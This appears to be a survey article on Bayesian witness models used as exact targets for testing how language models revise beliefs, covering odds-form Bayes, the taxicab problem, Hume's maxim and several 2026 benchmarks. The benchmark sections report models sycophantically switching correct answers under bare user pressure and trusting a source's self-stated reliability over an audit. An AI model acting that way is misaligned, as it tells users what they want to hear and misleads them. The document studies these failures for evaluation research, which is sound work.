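# Bayesian witness models as ground truth for testing machine belief revision

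## What it means to test belief revision against a computed answer

A witness model is a small probability model of a hidden fact and of the reports that sources make about it. Given how likely the fact was beforehand and how often each source errs, anyone can calculate how strongly to believe it once the reports are in. Mathematicians began working on such problems at the end of the seventeenth century, with courtrooms, miracles and ancient history in mind. Since 2025 researchers have used these problems to test language models. They describe the sources and their reports in a prompt, ask the model for a probability and compare its answer with the calculated one. Language models now routinely weigh reports from different sources. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, point to retrieved documents, exchanges between several models and stored memories,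 where several texts often come from one source.

Suppose a language model answers "yes" to a question with 80% confidence, and a source that is right 75% of the time then says "no". The model should lower its confidence to account for the evidence, but switching to "no" would give the source too much weight. *Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) builds a benchmark from this situation. A source contradicts the model's answer, with a note that it "independently reports the correct answer with probability r". The model should switch only when r exceeds its confidence in its first answer. If r = 0.75, it should switch from an answer held with 70% confidence but not from one held with 80%. If r = 0.5, it should never switch. Scoring models against this rule avoids rewarding stubbornness or gullibility, as simply counting how often they kept or changed their answers would.

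### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The prior is the probability before the reports arrive, and the posterior is the probability after. Bayes' theorem connects the two. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 80% becomes odds of 4 to 1:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the reports if the claim is true, divided by their probability if it is false. Here the claim is that the answer is "yes". The source says "no" with probability 0.25 if the claim is true, by mistake, and with probability 0.75 if it is false, so the ratio is 1/3. The model's odds fall from 4 (80%) to 4/3 (57%), so it should keep its answer but with much less confidence. If it had started at 70%, its odds would have fallen from 7/3 to 7/9 (44%), and it should have changed its answer.

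Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1−p), so the example becomes 1.39 − 1.10 = 0.29, which converts back to 57%. The same report subtracts 1.10 from any starting log-odds, but it lowers a probability of 80% by 23 percentage points and one of 99% by only 2. Judging revisions by percentage points alone can therefore lead someone to mistake a correct small revision for a failure to update enough.

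Now a second source, also right three times in four, says "no" as well. If the two reports are conditionally independent, the model subtracts another 1.10 and arrives at 31%. Conditional independence means that once the truth is fixed, one report doesn't change the probability of another. The reports can still be correlated while the truth is unknown. Starting from an even chance, one "no" raises the probability that the next source will say "no" from 50% to 62.5%, because it makes "no" more likely to be the truth. If the truth is fixed at "no", that probability is 75% whatever the other source said. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, describe each source as responding to the matter it reports on, perhaps inaccurately, but unaffected by what the others report. If the second source had copied the first, the reports would not be conditionally independent,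 and the right answer would stay at 57%.

### The basic witness model

In its plainest form the model has one hidden yes-or-no fact and a number of sources, each of which makes a positive or a negative report. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, describe each source by two numbers. The hit rate is the probability that it reports the claim when the claim is true, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that it reports the claim when the claim is false. For n positive and m negative reports from sources with the same two rates, their formula comes to this in odds form:

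posterior odds = prior odds × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)^n × ((1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate))^m

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate need not sum to 1. Suppose a medical test has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, and the prior is 20%. A positive result triples the odds, which raises the probability to 43%. A negative result divides the odds by seven, which lowers it to about 3%, so a negative result from this test is much stronger evidence than a positive one. A single reliability number r is enough only when the source is equally accurate whether the claim is true or false, with a hit rate of r and a false-alarm rate of 1 − r. When the two rates are equal, the source is a randomiser, meaning that its reports do not depend on the truth. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and belief should not change.

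Haenni and Hartmann list three simplifications behind the formula: there are only two hypotheses, the sources are alike, and their reports are conditionally independent. An exact answer requires none of these. In the test by Shao and colleagues, two sources make three reports each, and the reports of one source may be correlated. Six yes-or-no reports can form 64 patterns, and a short program tabulates the probability of each pattern when the fact is true and when it is false. Independence makes the table easier to build, because two rates then generate all of it, but an exact answer can be computed from any complete table.

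### Four conditions for an exact target

An exact target is the single posterior probability fixed by the information shown to the tested model. It exists when a test has:

1. a stated prior for the hidden fact;
2. a probability for every possible pattern of reports, given each state of the fact;
3. a stated reporting rule, which decides what reports come through and when there is silence;
4. disclosure of all three to the tested model.

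The prior is easy to forget because people often mistake a witness's reliability for the probability that the claim is true. Suppose a witness answers a yes-or-no question correctly nine times in ten, whichever answer is true. A "yes" from this witness makes the claim 90% probable only if it was 50% probable beforehand.

Two urns in Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, from the early nineteenth century, show why the report probabilities need a condition of their own. The first urn holds a thousand numbers. Someone draws one, and a witness who lies one time in ten announces number 79. The second holds 999 black balls and one white ball, and the same witness announces white. Both events had a prior of one in a thousand, and the witness is equally honest about both. Yet the right posterior is 90% for number 79 and 9/1008, less than 1%, for the white ball. A liar at the first urn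 has 999 false numbers to choose from and would rarely pick 79, but a liar who has seen a black ball can only say "white". Laplace then supposes that the witness has an interest in announcing 79 and picks it in one lie out of nine, which lowers the posterior from 90% to 7.5%. Knowing that the witness is right nine times in ten is therefore not enough to calculate the posterior, which also requires the probability of the specific report he gave.

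Strictly, the reporting rule is part of those probabilities, but it deserves a separate line because a test can give accurate figures for every source and still omit the rule. If an intermediary collects many reports and forwards only the "yes" reports, those are weaker evidence than their sources' error rates suggest, and the absence of a report may also be evidence.

The meaning of a wrong answer depends on what the prompt discloses. In the example of the model at 80%, the experimenter might know that the source has r = 0.75 while the prompt mentions only "a colleague". A model that takes colleagues to be right 60% of the time should answer 73%. Compared with the experimenter's 57%, this looks like stubbornness, even though the model's arithmetic is correct. Shao and colleagues therefore state in the prompt the prior, how the reports are generated, their reliability, how strongly they are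 correlated and the source of each one. They leave out the true state and the posterior. The model then doesn't have to estimate reliability, so any remaining gap is a failure to weigh evidence. They compare this to the way engineers test estimators in simulations where they know the truth and the noise.

In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked disclosure by writing a calculator that reads only the prompt. It recovered the target for every transcript in their fixed test sets, which is good evidence that the prompts contain the necessary numbers. It is weaker evidence that they state the necessary assumptions, because a programmer can build an assumption into the calculator, such as how reliable sources tend to be before anyone has seen their record, without including it in the prompt.

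### Why known answers are not enough

Most question sets for language models come with an answer key, but the key can't serve as ground truth for belief revision because it records what is true, not how confident one should be on given evidence. If a source with r = 0.75 says "yes" to a question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand, the right confidence in "yes" is 75%, even in the quarter of cases where the correct answer is "no".

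Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) on SciQ, a set of science questions with known answers. They compared models' confidence with and without supporting evidence, and varied whether the evidence came from a professor's peer-reviewed paper or an anonymous blog post. All the evidence favoured the correct answer, so any rise in confidence moved the models towards the truth. But the known answers are not enough to determine whether a blog post should raise confidence from 60% to 65% or to 90%.

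With a large labelled set, we can check whether a model's confidence is accurate on average. About three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence should be correct. But passing this check is little evidence that the model revises its beliefs well, because a model that ignores every report and always answers 50% would pass on a set where half the claims are true.

Labels for the direction of a revision come somewhat closer to a computed answer. Jhang's own study used everyday inferences with an added sentence that human annotators had marked as strengthening or weakening the conclusion. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should weaken that conclusion. Across 15 model configurations, the average movement in the marked direction ranged from 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. Either figure could be too small or too large,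 so Jhang makes no claim about the proper size. The same limit applies to prompts that name a source without giving its error rates. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt that attributes an answer to a source and asks "What do you think now?" One variant asks for Bayesian updating, with larger revisions for more reliable sources, but gives no error rates. Such a test can show whether a model revises more for a better source, but it has no exact target for the size of the revision.

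### From Hooper to Bayesian networks

The earliest calculations used no prior. In Hooper's *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, published anonymously in 1699, each further witness removes a fixed share of the remaining doubt, so two witnesses worth 5/6 of certainty each give 35/36. The rule gives this result for any claim, however improbable. In the witness model, two sources with r = 5/6 give 25/26 if the claim was an even bet, and about 2% if it was a one-in-a-thousand event. Hooper's rule also gives 1023/1024 for ten witnesses worth half of certainty each, whereas ten sources that are right half the time on a yes-or-no question should not change belief. In 1977 the philosopher L. J. Cohen attacked a rule of this form with a case recounted in Gottlob's *Bayes' Theorem and the cMPE-Method*. Two witnesses, each only 25% reliable, agree that a criminal was a man. The rule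 gives 44% for a man and, when applied to the opposite claim, 94% for a woman. Bayes' theorem gives 10% for a man from an even prior, because agreement between two sources who are usually wrong is evidence against what they agree on.

Condorcet, in *Suite du mémoire sur le calcul des probabilités* (1784), took into account how probable a fact is before anyone testifies to it. He gave a probability of about one in four to the claim that the seven kings of Rome reigned for 257 years in all, so believing it at 9,999 in 10,000 would require historians who err about once in 30,000 times. Laplace, in *Théorie Analytique des Probabilités*, gave the formula for any number of equally truthful witnesses who agree, and warned that it holds only when the fact is as likely as not beforehand. He added that the agreement of two witnesses is much weaker evidence if they could hear one another. George Boole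 examined how to combine testimonies in a prize essay of 1857, and Haenni and Hartmann credit him with a version of Laplace's formula that includes a prior. In the twentieth century, epistemologists took up the problem, and C. I. Lewis (1946) asked how much the agreement of independent reports can support their content. Bovens and Hartmann, who cite Lewis, recast the problem as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each hidden fact to the report about it and missing arrows stand for conditional independence. A computer can then calculate the posterior for models far too complex for a formula.

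### The right answer to a stated problem

Haenni and Hartmann distinguish how a source really behaves, which may be unknowable, from what someone knows about it. Their models represent only the knowledge. An exact answer computed from such a model is therefore correct for the problem as stated, and no discovery about real witnesses could confirm or refute it. Someone who met the contradicting source in real life might well doubt that it is 75% accurate, since people misjudge their own accuracy and sometimes lie about it. A tested model that answered 65% because of such doubts would be reasoning sensibly about people, but its answer would be wrong because the 75% is a premise of the problem.

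## One witness with a stated reliability

Suppose a claim has prior probability p. A witness who is right with probability r, whether the claim is true or false, says that it is true. Either the claim is true and the witness is right, which has probability p × r, or the claim is false and the witness is wrong, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − r). The posterior is the share of correct reports in the total:

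posterior = pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r))

On the log-odds scale the report adds log(r/(1 − r)), which is 1.39 for a witness who is right 80% of the time.

### The taxicab problem

The best-known problem of this kind concerns a cab in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman put to many people, reported in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (1981), 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness identifies the cab as Blue. The court tests the witness under the same conditions and finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

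Out of 1,000 such accidents, 150 involve Blue cabs, and the witness calls 120 of them Blue. The other 850 involve Green cabs, and he calls 170 of those Blue. So when he says "Blue", he is right in 120 of 290 cases (12/29, or 41%). His report nearly triples the probability that the cab was Blue, but Green remains more likely.

The typical answer was 80%, as if the mix of cabs did not matter. Yet when Tversky and Kahneman left out the witness, almost everyone answered 15%. When they made the two companies the same size but gave Green cabs 85% of the accidents, the median answer fell from 80% to 60%. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the drop to causal reasoning, since people can infer from the accident figures that Green drivers are reckless but can infer nothing similar about a particular cab from the number of cabs on the road. Koehler, in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, later objected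 that psychologists had exaggerated the idea that people ignore base rates. On his reading, people almost always use them, to a degree that depends on the task.

Tversky and Kahneman treat 41% as correct in both versions, but only the accident version states the prior. In the original, 15% is the prior only if a Blue cab is as likely as a Green one to have such an accident. If Blue cabs had accidents twice as often, the right answer would be 59%. A test for language models should therefore use the accident version with new numbers, since the answer 41% may be in a model's training data. The prior should also be well away from 50%, because at 50% a model that ignored it would still give the right answer.

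### Sources that are useless or usually wrong

A source with r = 0.5 adds log 1 = 0, so its report should not change the model's belief. This null case is especially useful for testing because the experimenter can recognise an error without knowing what the model believed beforehand.

When a witness's reliability is below 0.5, his report lowers the probability of what he reports. If the cab witness were right 20% of the time about each colour, his "Blue" would be the same evidence as "Green" from a witness who is right 80% of the time, and the probability of a Blue cab would fall from 15% to 4%.

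Assigning a source a reliability of 0.5 is a strong claim about it, which is different from having no information. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), a language model must identify which of two urns a chip came from, with help from a reporter who is truthful 80% of the time. The prompt omits that figure, so the model must estimate the reporter's reliability from a short description such as "another participant". If the model makes no judgment about the reporter, its reliability estimate becomes 1/2 and the report has no weight. This default is a choice about how to treat unknown reporters, and the prompt doesn't show that it is correct.

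### When "80% accurate" does not fix the answer

The court in the cab problem found that the witness was right 80% of the time about *each* colour. Suppose it had shown him equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs and announced only that he was right 80% of the time overall. Many different witnesses fit that description:

| Hit rate (says "Blue" when the cab is Blue) | False-alarm rate (says "Blue" when it is Green) | Probability of Blue after "Blue" |
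|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 31% |
| 80% | 20% | 41% |
| 60% | 0% | 100% |

The right answer could be anything from 31% to 100%. The overall figure is even less informative if the court tested the witness on the city's mix of cabs, because a witness who always said "Green" without looking would score 85%.

*Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (Araya, 2025) includes a puzzle that gives both error rates. A card is next to a cat 90% of the time. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when it is not. The cat says, "It is not next to me." In 100 cases, the cat says this falsely 18 times and truthfully 9 times, so the probability that the card is next to the cat is still 18/27, or 67%. Araya gave the puzzle to language models that reason in writing before they answer. They did not count cases this way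 without being told to, and did so inconsistently when told.

A question that omits one of the two rates can still set a useful limit on the answer. Tversky and Kahneman recount a question that Casscells and colleagues put to 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%. How likely is someone with a positive result to have the disease? The most common answer was 95%. The accepted answer of 2% assumes that the test detects every case, which the question does not state. With a hit rate of 50%, the answer would be 1%. The exact answer depends on the missing hit rate, but it cannot exceed 2%, so 95% is wrong.

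### More than two possible answers

On a multiple-choice question a source can be wrong in several ways. Let there be k possible answers, and let the source be right with probability r and otherwise pick one of the k − 1 wrong answers at random. It then gives any particular wrong answer with probability (1 − r)/(k − 1). A report therefore favours its answer over any one rival by

r(k − 1) / (1 − r)

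With two answers, the likelihood ratio is r/(1 − r). With four, a source that is right only half the time triples the odds of the answer it names against each of the others. The ratio equals 1 when r = 1/k, so a source on a four-way question is useless if it is right 25% of the time. Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* has an example of a witness who tells the truth four times in ten about a number drawn from an urn. His report makes the number he names less likely than before if the urn holds two numbers, but more likely if it holds three, because he is then right more often than a random guess, which would be right one time in three.

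The formula gives the wrong probability when some errors are more likely than others. If a witness names a car's colour as black, navy, white or red, is right 70% of the time about each, and spreads his errors evenly, then "black" favours black over navy by 0.7/0.1, or 7 to 1. But if he mistakes navy only for black, he says "black" for 30% of navy cars, and the ratio drops to 7 to 3. If the four colours were equally likely beforehand and his errors on the other colours are evenly spread, the probability of black after his report is 58% instead of 70%. A prompt that gives r for a multiple-choice question must therefore also state how the errors are distributed.

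In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, four-option multiple-choice questions. They added a hint from a predictor that "is correct with probability 25% and otherwise chooses uniformly among the three incorrect options", and varied the percentage from 0 to 100. They ran each question hundreds of times with and without the hint and counted how often the model chose the hinted option.

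Without a hint, both models chose the option that the hint would name 49% of the time. A predictor with 25% accuracy should have changed nothing, but the rate rose to 72% for Gemma and 85% for Qwen. A hint with a stated accuracy of 0% rules out the option it names, yet the models chose that option 73% and 79% of the time. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the option's log-odds, but it added 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. The models could use explicit negative evidence, since "A professor thinks the answer is not (X)" moved both of them away from X. But they failed to work out that when a source has very low accuracy, its answer is evidence against that answer.

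At 25% reliability, the correct shift is zero from any prior, so it doesn't matter there if the frequency of a model's answers is a poor measure of its prior belief. It would matter for the size of the shift at 75% or 95%. Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger models make the same mistake.

### Hume's maxim and the lottery

David Hume argued that no testimony can establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event. Millican's *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* (2025) examines what this means for events that are merely improbable. For these, the rule would be to believe a report only if the event is more probable than an error by the witness.

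This is correct for yes-or-no reports from a source that is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. The formula at the start gives a posterior above one half when pr > (1 − p)(1 − r), which simplifies to p > 1 − r. This means that the event's prior probability must be greater than the probability of an error. Millican's example is a test with 99.9% accuracy for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. An error is a thousand times more probable than the condition, so a positive result is right only about once in a thousand times.

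The usual reply to Hume is a lottery example in which a reader should believe a report of an improbable event. A newspaper that prints the winning number correctly 99% of the time reports that 718 won, out of 1,000 possible numbers. By Hume's maxim, nobody should believe the report, because the probability of an error is 1% and the prior probability of a win for 718 was only 0.1%. But an error can take 999 forms, as with Laplace's urn of a thousand numbers. If the newspaper picks a wrong number at random when it errs, it is 99 × 999 times as likely to print 718 if 718 won as if any particular other number won. Each of the 999 other numbers was as likely to win as 718, so the odds are 99 to 1 that 718 won, and the reader should believe the report with 99% confidence.

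Richard Price, who published Bayes's essay after Bayes died, drew too strong a conclusion from cases like this. He held that testimony would "communicate its own probability to every event reported by it", so that a witness who errs one time in ten makes anything he reports 90% probable. This is true in the lottery, where all the numbers are equally likely and the errors are evenly spread, but not in the cab problem or in another of Millican's examples, a draw with four outcomes of very different probability. If a newspaper that is right 97% of the time reports an outcome with a prior of about 1%, the posterior is 49%. For an outcome with a prior of about one in 10,000, it is just under 1%.

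Millican repairs the maxim by comparing the event with a false report *of that particular event*. In the witness model, this means replacing the overall error rate with the false-alarm rate. For miracles, this turns a logical question into a psychological one. Hume remarked that people greatly enjoy surprise and wonder, and that believers may strongly wish to promote their cause. If he was right, false reports cluster on miracles, much as the witness's mistakes about navy cars cluster on black.

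### Evidence or mere pressure

When a user tells a language model that its answer is wrong, the model has to decide whether the user knows something. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, July 2026) presents a benchmark that varies whether the user does, while keeping the disagreement the same. Each problem has two possible states, equally likely at first, and a set of signals with stated likelihood ratios, so adding log-odds gives the posterior. After the model commits to an answer, a user of stated reliability may disagree. The disagreement counts as evidence, weighted by that reliability, and has no weight if the reliability is 0.5. In other variants a user applies pressure, which the benchmark classes as a "forbidden" influence that should never change the answer.

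The table gives the share of answers that two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 changed.

| What changed | Correct response | 7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure without evidence | Keep | 77% | 91% |
| A random source disagrees | Keep | 54% | 92% |
| A reliable source disagrees | Switch if r exceeds the model's confidence | 60% | 92% |
| The signals now favour the other state | Switch | 98% | 92% |
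| Only the style or the user's prestige | Keep | 0% | 0% |

The models handled the signals well, so they could do the task, but they hardly used a person's stated reliability. The 7B model changed its answer in response to a random source almost as often as to a reliable one, and the 3B model made no distinction between them. These rates count only changed answers, so they miss changes in confidence that leave the answer the same.

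The 54% for the random source is stronger evidence of a fault than the 77% for bare pressure. The prompt states that the random source is right half the time, so keeping the answer follows from Bayes' theorem. For bare pressure, the benchmark's designers decided that the right weight is zero. In a witness model, disagreement has no weight only if users disagree equally often with right and wrong answers. Suppose they object to 40% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. An objection then doubles the odds that the answer is wrong. A model that was 80% confident should drop to 67% and keep its answer, but one that was 60% confident should drop to 43% and switch.

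Yang and Yeung acknowledge that a disagreeing user is "at once social pressure and a possible information source". There is a good argument for their choice in this benchmark, because a user who has seen only the model's signals can help only by noticing a mistake, and the 7B model's first answers were right 98% of the time. But this argument assumes that the user has no private information, and the target is exact only if the prompt includes that assumption. One added sentence would be enough, for instance that this user objects to right and wrong answers equally often. He would then be a randomiser, and the correct response to his insistence would follow from the stated facts.

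Yang and Yeung's proposed remedy also relies on this stipulation. They run the model a second time on a prompt without the pressure and copy part of the internal state from that run into the original one. On the benchmark, this removed all the unjustified switches and kept all the justified ones. But someone must first decide which sentences are pressure and which are evidence. That is harder with ordinary questions, because a user may well know the answer, and whether it is rational to defer depends on how often users are right.

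### Switching only when r exceeds p

The benchmark in Yang and Yeung's *Resist, Update, Reject*, published in September, avoids this difficulty by stating the source's reliability, r. Its rule is that the model should switch answers only if r > p, where p is the probability of the model's answer before the source contradicts it. The odds on that answer start at p/(1 − p), and the contradiction multiplies them by (1 − r)/r. The result is below 1, making the other answer more likely, exactly when r/(1 − r) > p/(1 − p), and so when r > p. This is Hume's maxim again. The model should accept the other answer when its prior probability, 1 − p, exceeds the source's probability of error, 1 − r.

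The rule requires a source that is independent of the evidence behind the model's first answer, which is why the prompt includes the word "independently". It also requires a question with only two possible answers. Suppose that on a question with four options, the model gives 70% to its own answer and 2% to the one the source names. Even if the source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, it must be right more than 92% of the time to justify a switch.

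Yang and Yeung first examined a common way of training models against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The training examples reward a model for keeping its answer under bare pressure and for changing it when a source offers testimony. None of the rewards depends on whether the source is reliable. Yang and Yeung trained Qwen2.5-7B on such examples and varied the weight on those that call for a change:

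| Weight on examples that call for a change | Accepts a reliable source | Rejects a random source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 30% |
| 1 | 83% | 3% |
| 2 | 97% | 0% |
| No training | 67% | 52% |

More weight made the model more likely to believe every source. No setting produced a model that was good at both tasks, and the untrained model distinguished the two sources better than any trained one. This makes sense, because rewards that treat the sources alike can't teach a model to tell them apart.

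They then trained it by preference optimisation, which shows a model a better and a worse response to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely. The correct response in each example followed from r > p, with confidence levels from 60% to 90% and stated reliabilities from 50% to 95%. The same reliability can justify switching from one answer but not from another, so memorising a response for each reliability doesn't work. The share of correct decisions rose from 64% to 84%. The starting figure was poor, since a model that never switched would score 58% if every combination of the six training reliabilities and four confidence levels counted equally. Explaining the rule in the prompt, without training, raised the score to 72%. Training the model only to imitate the correct responses resulted in a score of 50%. Preference optimisation also worked on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, raising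 its accuracy from 60% to 87%.

The trained Qwen model learned only an approximation of the rule. Over three training runs, the witness reliability at which it began to switch averaged about 0.75 for answers held with 60% confidence and 0.89 for answers held with 90% confidence, compared with correct thresholds of 0.60 and 0.90. It kept its weaker answers too often, and its threshold rose with confidence only about half as fast as it should have. On reliabilities absent from training, such as 0.75, it made the correct decision 66% of the time.

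The model's score also depended on how the reliability was worded. After training on decimals, it still scored 81% with percentages, such as "correct 75% of the time", but only 43% with frequencies, such as "correct on about 3 of 4 comparable cases". People tend to find frequencies easier than probabilities. Araya describes a study in which sixth-graders given counts did as well at Bayesian problems as adults given probabilities. Part of the model's drop might be reasonable, since "3 of 4" could mean a record of just four cases, which would leave the true reliability uncertain. But that uncertainty would change the correct decision only when the model's confidence was close to the stated reliability, so it is unlikely to explain so low a score.

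The most serious failure came when the source misstated its own reliability. Yang and Yeung added an independent audit that gave the source's real reliability, then had the source claim a different figure. The right decision follows the audit, just as the court in the cab problem relies on its own test of the witness's eyesight and not on his opinion of it. The trained model followed the audit in 25% of cases, compared with 46% before training. The source's stated figure had been correct in every training example, so the model had learned to treat it as a fact instead of a claim. Moving the audit closer to the question raised the share to 56%, but the model's decisions then hardly depended on the reliability. Yang and Yeung conclude that a model would need training examples in which audits and claims conflict. Without them, a dishonest source could persuade the model by overstating its own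 accuracy.

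## Reading a model's belief and scoring it

Yang and Yeung recorded whether a model kept or changed its answer, but an experimenter needs a probability from the model to compare it with an exact target. The table lists four ways to read a model's belief and what each would show for a model that is 63% confident in "yes".

| Method | What the experimenter records | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | The percentage the model writes | 63% |
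| Next-token probability | The probability the model gives to "yes" as its next word | 63% to 100% |
| Repeated sampling | The share of "yes" answers over many runs | 63% to 100% |
| Forced choice | One answer, "yes" or "no" | "Yes" |

The exact target is a degree of belief, so it can be compared directly only with the probability the model states. To maximize accuracy, a model that is 63% confident in "yes" should answer "yes" every time. Its next-token probability for "yes" and its share of "yes" answers would then both be close to 100%. They equal 63% only if the model answers "yes" in proportion to its confidence, so a reading of 95% on either measure does not prove overconfidence.

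Next-token probabilities have two further problems. First, a model may put much of its probability on words other than "yes" and "no", so the experimenter has to check the combined probability of the two answers. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) compares next-token probabilities with sampled answers that a second model sorted into "real" and "not real". Belief in invented entities was higher when measured by next-token probabilities. Second, when a model writes before it answers, its next word depends on what it has just written. When Jhang asked GPT-4.1 mini for five probability estimates, the model seems to have drafted the numbers and then copied them out in about three quarters of its replies. Once it had written the draft, it was almost certain to repeat the same numbers, however unsure it was about the claim.

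A forced choice shows only which side of 50% the belief is on, but varying the stakes narrows it down. If a model bets on "yes" when it risks 1 to win 1, but refuses when it risks 2 to win 1, its belief should be between 50% and 67%. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) collected 16 outputs, including stated probabilities, decisions and bets, for each of 500 cases in three domains. They tested whether one hidden number per case could predict all 16 outputs. For the most capable models, it largely could, ranking cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Stated probabilities were a fairly good measure of this number, especially in capable models.

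### How much the readings disagree

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, took three of these readings on the same questions. Theirs is the experiment with the professor's paper and the anonymous blog post. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answered questions on science, trivia and school mathematics, with and without supporting text. For the stated number, the prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. For the other two readings it asked only for the guess. Kim and colleagues then recorded the guess's token probability, or the share of repeated runs that gave the most common answer. GPT-4o's average confidence on 200 mathematics problems was:

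| Reading | Without help | With a worked solution | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 92.4% | 99.1% | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| Token probability | 35.4% | 86.5% | 51.1 | 2.5 |
| Repeated sampling | 50.6% | 95.8% | 45.2 | 3.1 |

In percentage points, the token probability changed more than seven times as much as the stated number. In log-odds, the three changes are much closer, so the readings differ mainly in the model's initial confidence. The log-odds are rough because they are calculated from average confidences.

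These figures all measure the model's confidence in whatever it guessed, not a revised belief in a single claim. Accuracy rose from between 24% and 30% to 97%, so at least two thirds of the guesses must have changed. A test with an exact target should ask about the same named claim before and after the reports.

Different readings of a model's confidence can also move in opposite directions. When the supporting text came from a different trivia question, GPT-4o's stated confidence fell from 91.5% to 87.8%, while agreement among its sampled answers rose from 84.5% to 94.3%. On science questions, better evidence raised stated confidence and agreement among sampled answers but had no detectable effect on token probabilities.

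Other comparisons don't settle which reading is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study that favours stated numbers, one that favours token probabilities for less common questions, and one that favours agreement among samples. It also shows that the ranking can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers are the same. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), the probabilities that a model stated for its own choices differed from those implied by the choices it made. The model failed to predict its own behaviour, but that failure may not carry over to beliefs about a hidden fact.

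Even two ways of asking for a number can give different results. Jhang asked for the probability of a statement before and after new information, in separate calls. One prompt asked for a single percentage, and the other asked for five weighted estimates, which Jhang averaged. The table shows how often answers were extreme (at most 5% or at least 95%) and how far they moved in the direction human annotators had marked.

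| Model | Extreme answers, single number | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, single number | Movement, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 4% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42% | 5% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25% | 14% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24% | 18% | 22.0 points | 22.5 points |

Extreme answers make revision harder to measure, because a model that starts at 100% cannot move up. Asking for five estimates reduced extreme answers, but OLMo-2 then appeared to respond to evidence only a third as strongly. The apparent response of the stronger models changed much less. On a witness model, an experimenter could run both formats and see which comes closer to the target.

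### The Brier score and the mismatch

The usual score for a stated probability is the Brier score, the squared distance between the answer and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Let b be the exact target and q the model's answer. The claim is true with probability b, so the expected score is

b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q² = b − 2bq + q² = b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

The first term, b(1 − b), comes from uncertainty about the fact and is the same for every model. The second term, the mismatch, is the squared distance between the answer and the exact target. It is zero only when q = b, so a model gets the best expected score by reporting the exact target.

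Suppose a claim has a prior of 80%, and a witness with r = 0.70 says it is false. The exact target is 12/19, or about 63%. A model that ignores the witness and answers 80% has a mismatch of 0.028. Its expected Brier score is 0.261, compared with 0.233 for a model that answers with the exact target.

That gap is small compared with the random variation in individual outcomes. Scoring both models on whether the claims turned out true would take about 130 such cases before the expected gap reached two standard errors. If the error were only five percentage points, it would take about 1,500. Someone who knows the exact target can see either error in one answer. This is a large advantage when testing recent models, some of which are nearly perfect on problems with stated numbers.

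One answer is enough only if the model answers consistently. Over repeated runs, the average mismatch is the squared distance between the mean answer and the target, plus the variance of the answers. When Jhang asked Qwen3-8B the same question twice, the two answers differed by 9.6 points on average. If the answers are roughly normally distributed, their variance alone adds about 0.007 to the mismatch, a quarter of what ignoring the witness adds in the example. Experimenters should therefore report the error of the mean answer separately from the variance.

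### Errors near 0 and 1

Two other measures treat errors near certainty differently. The log-odds error is the distance between the answer and the target on the log-odds scale. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

b log(b/q) + (1 − b) log((1 − b)/(1 − q))

It plays the same role for the logarithmic score as the mismatch does for the Brier score. The logarithmic score penalises a model by −log of the probability it assigned to what happened. In each row below, a witness with r = 0.70 contradicts the claim.

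| Prior | Exact target | Model's answer | Mismatch | Log-odds error | Kullback-Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63.2% | 80% | 0.028 | 0.85 | 0.076 |
| 99% | 97.7% | 99% | 0.00017 | 0.85 | 0.0063 |
| 99% | 97.7% | 99.9% | 0.00049 | 3.16 | 0.050 |
| 99% | 97.7% | 100% | 0.00053 | Infinite | Infinite |

In the first two rows, the model ignores the witness. The log-odds error is the same in both, but the mismatch is more than 160 times smaller in the second. Even so, in the second row the model gives a 1% chance that the claim is false when the correct figure is 2.3%, and that difference could matter a great deal if the claim is that a bridge is safe. The log-odds error better measures whether a model gave a report its proper weight, while the mismatch better shows how far its probabilities are from the correct ones in absolute terms.

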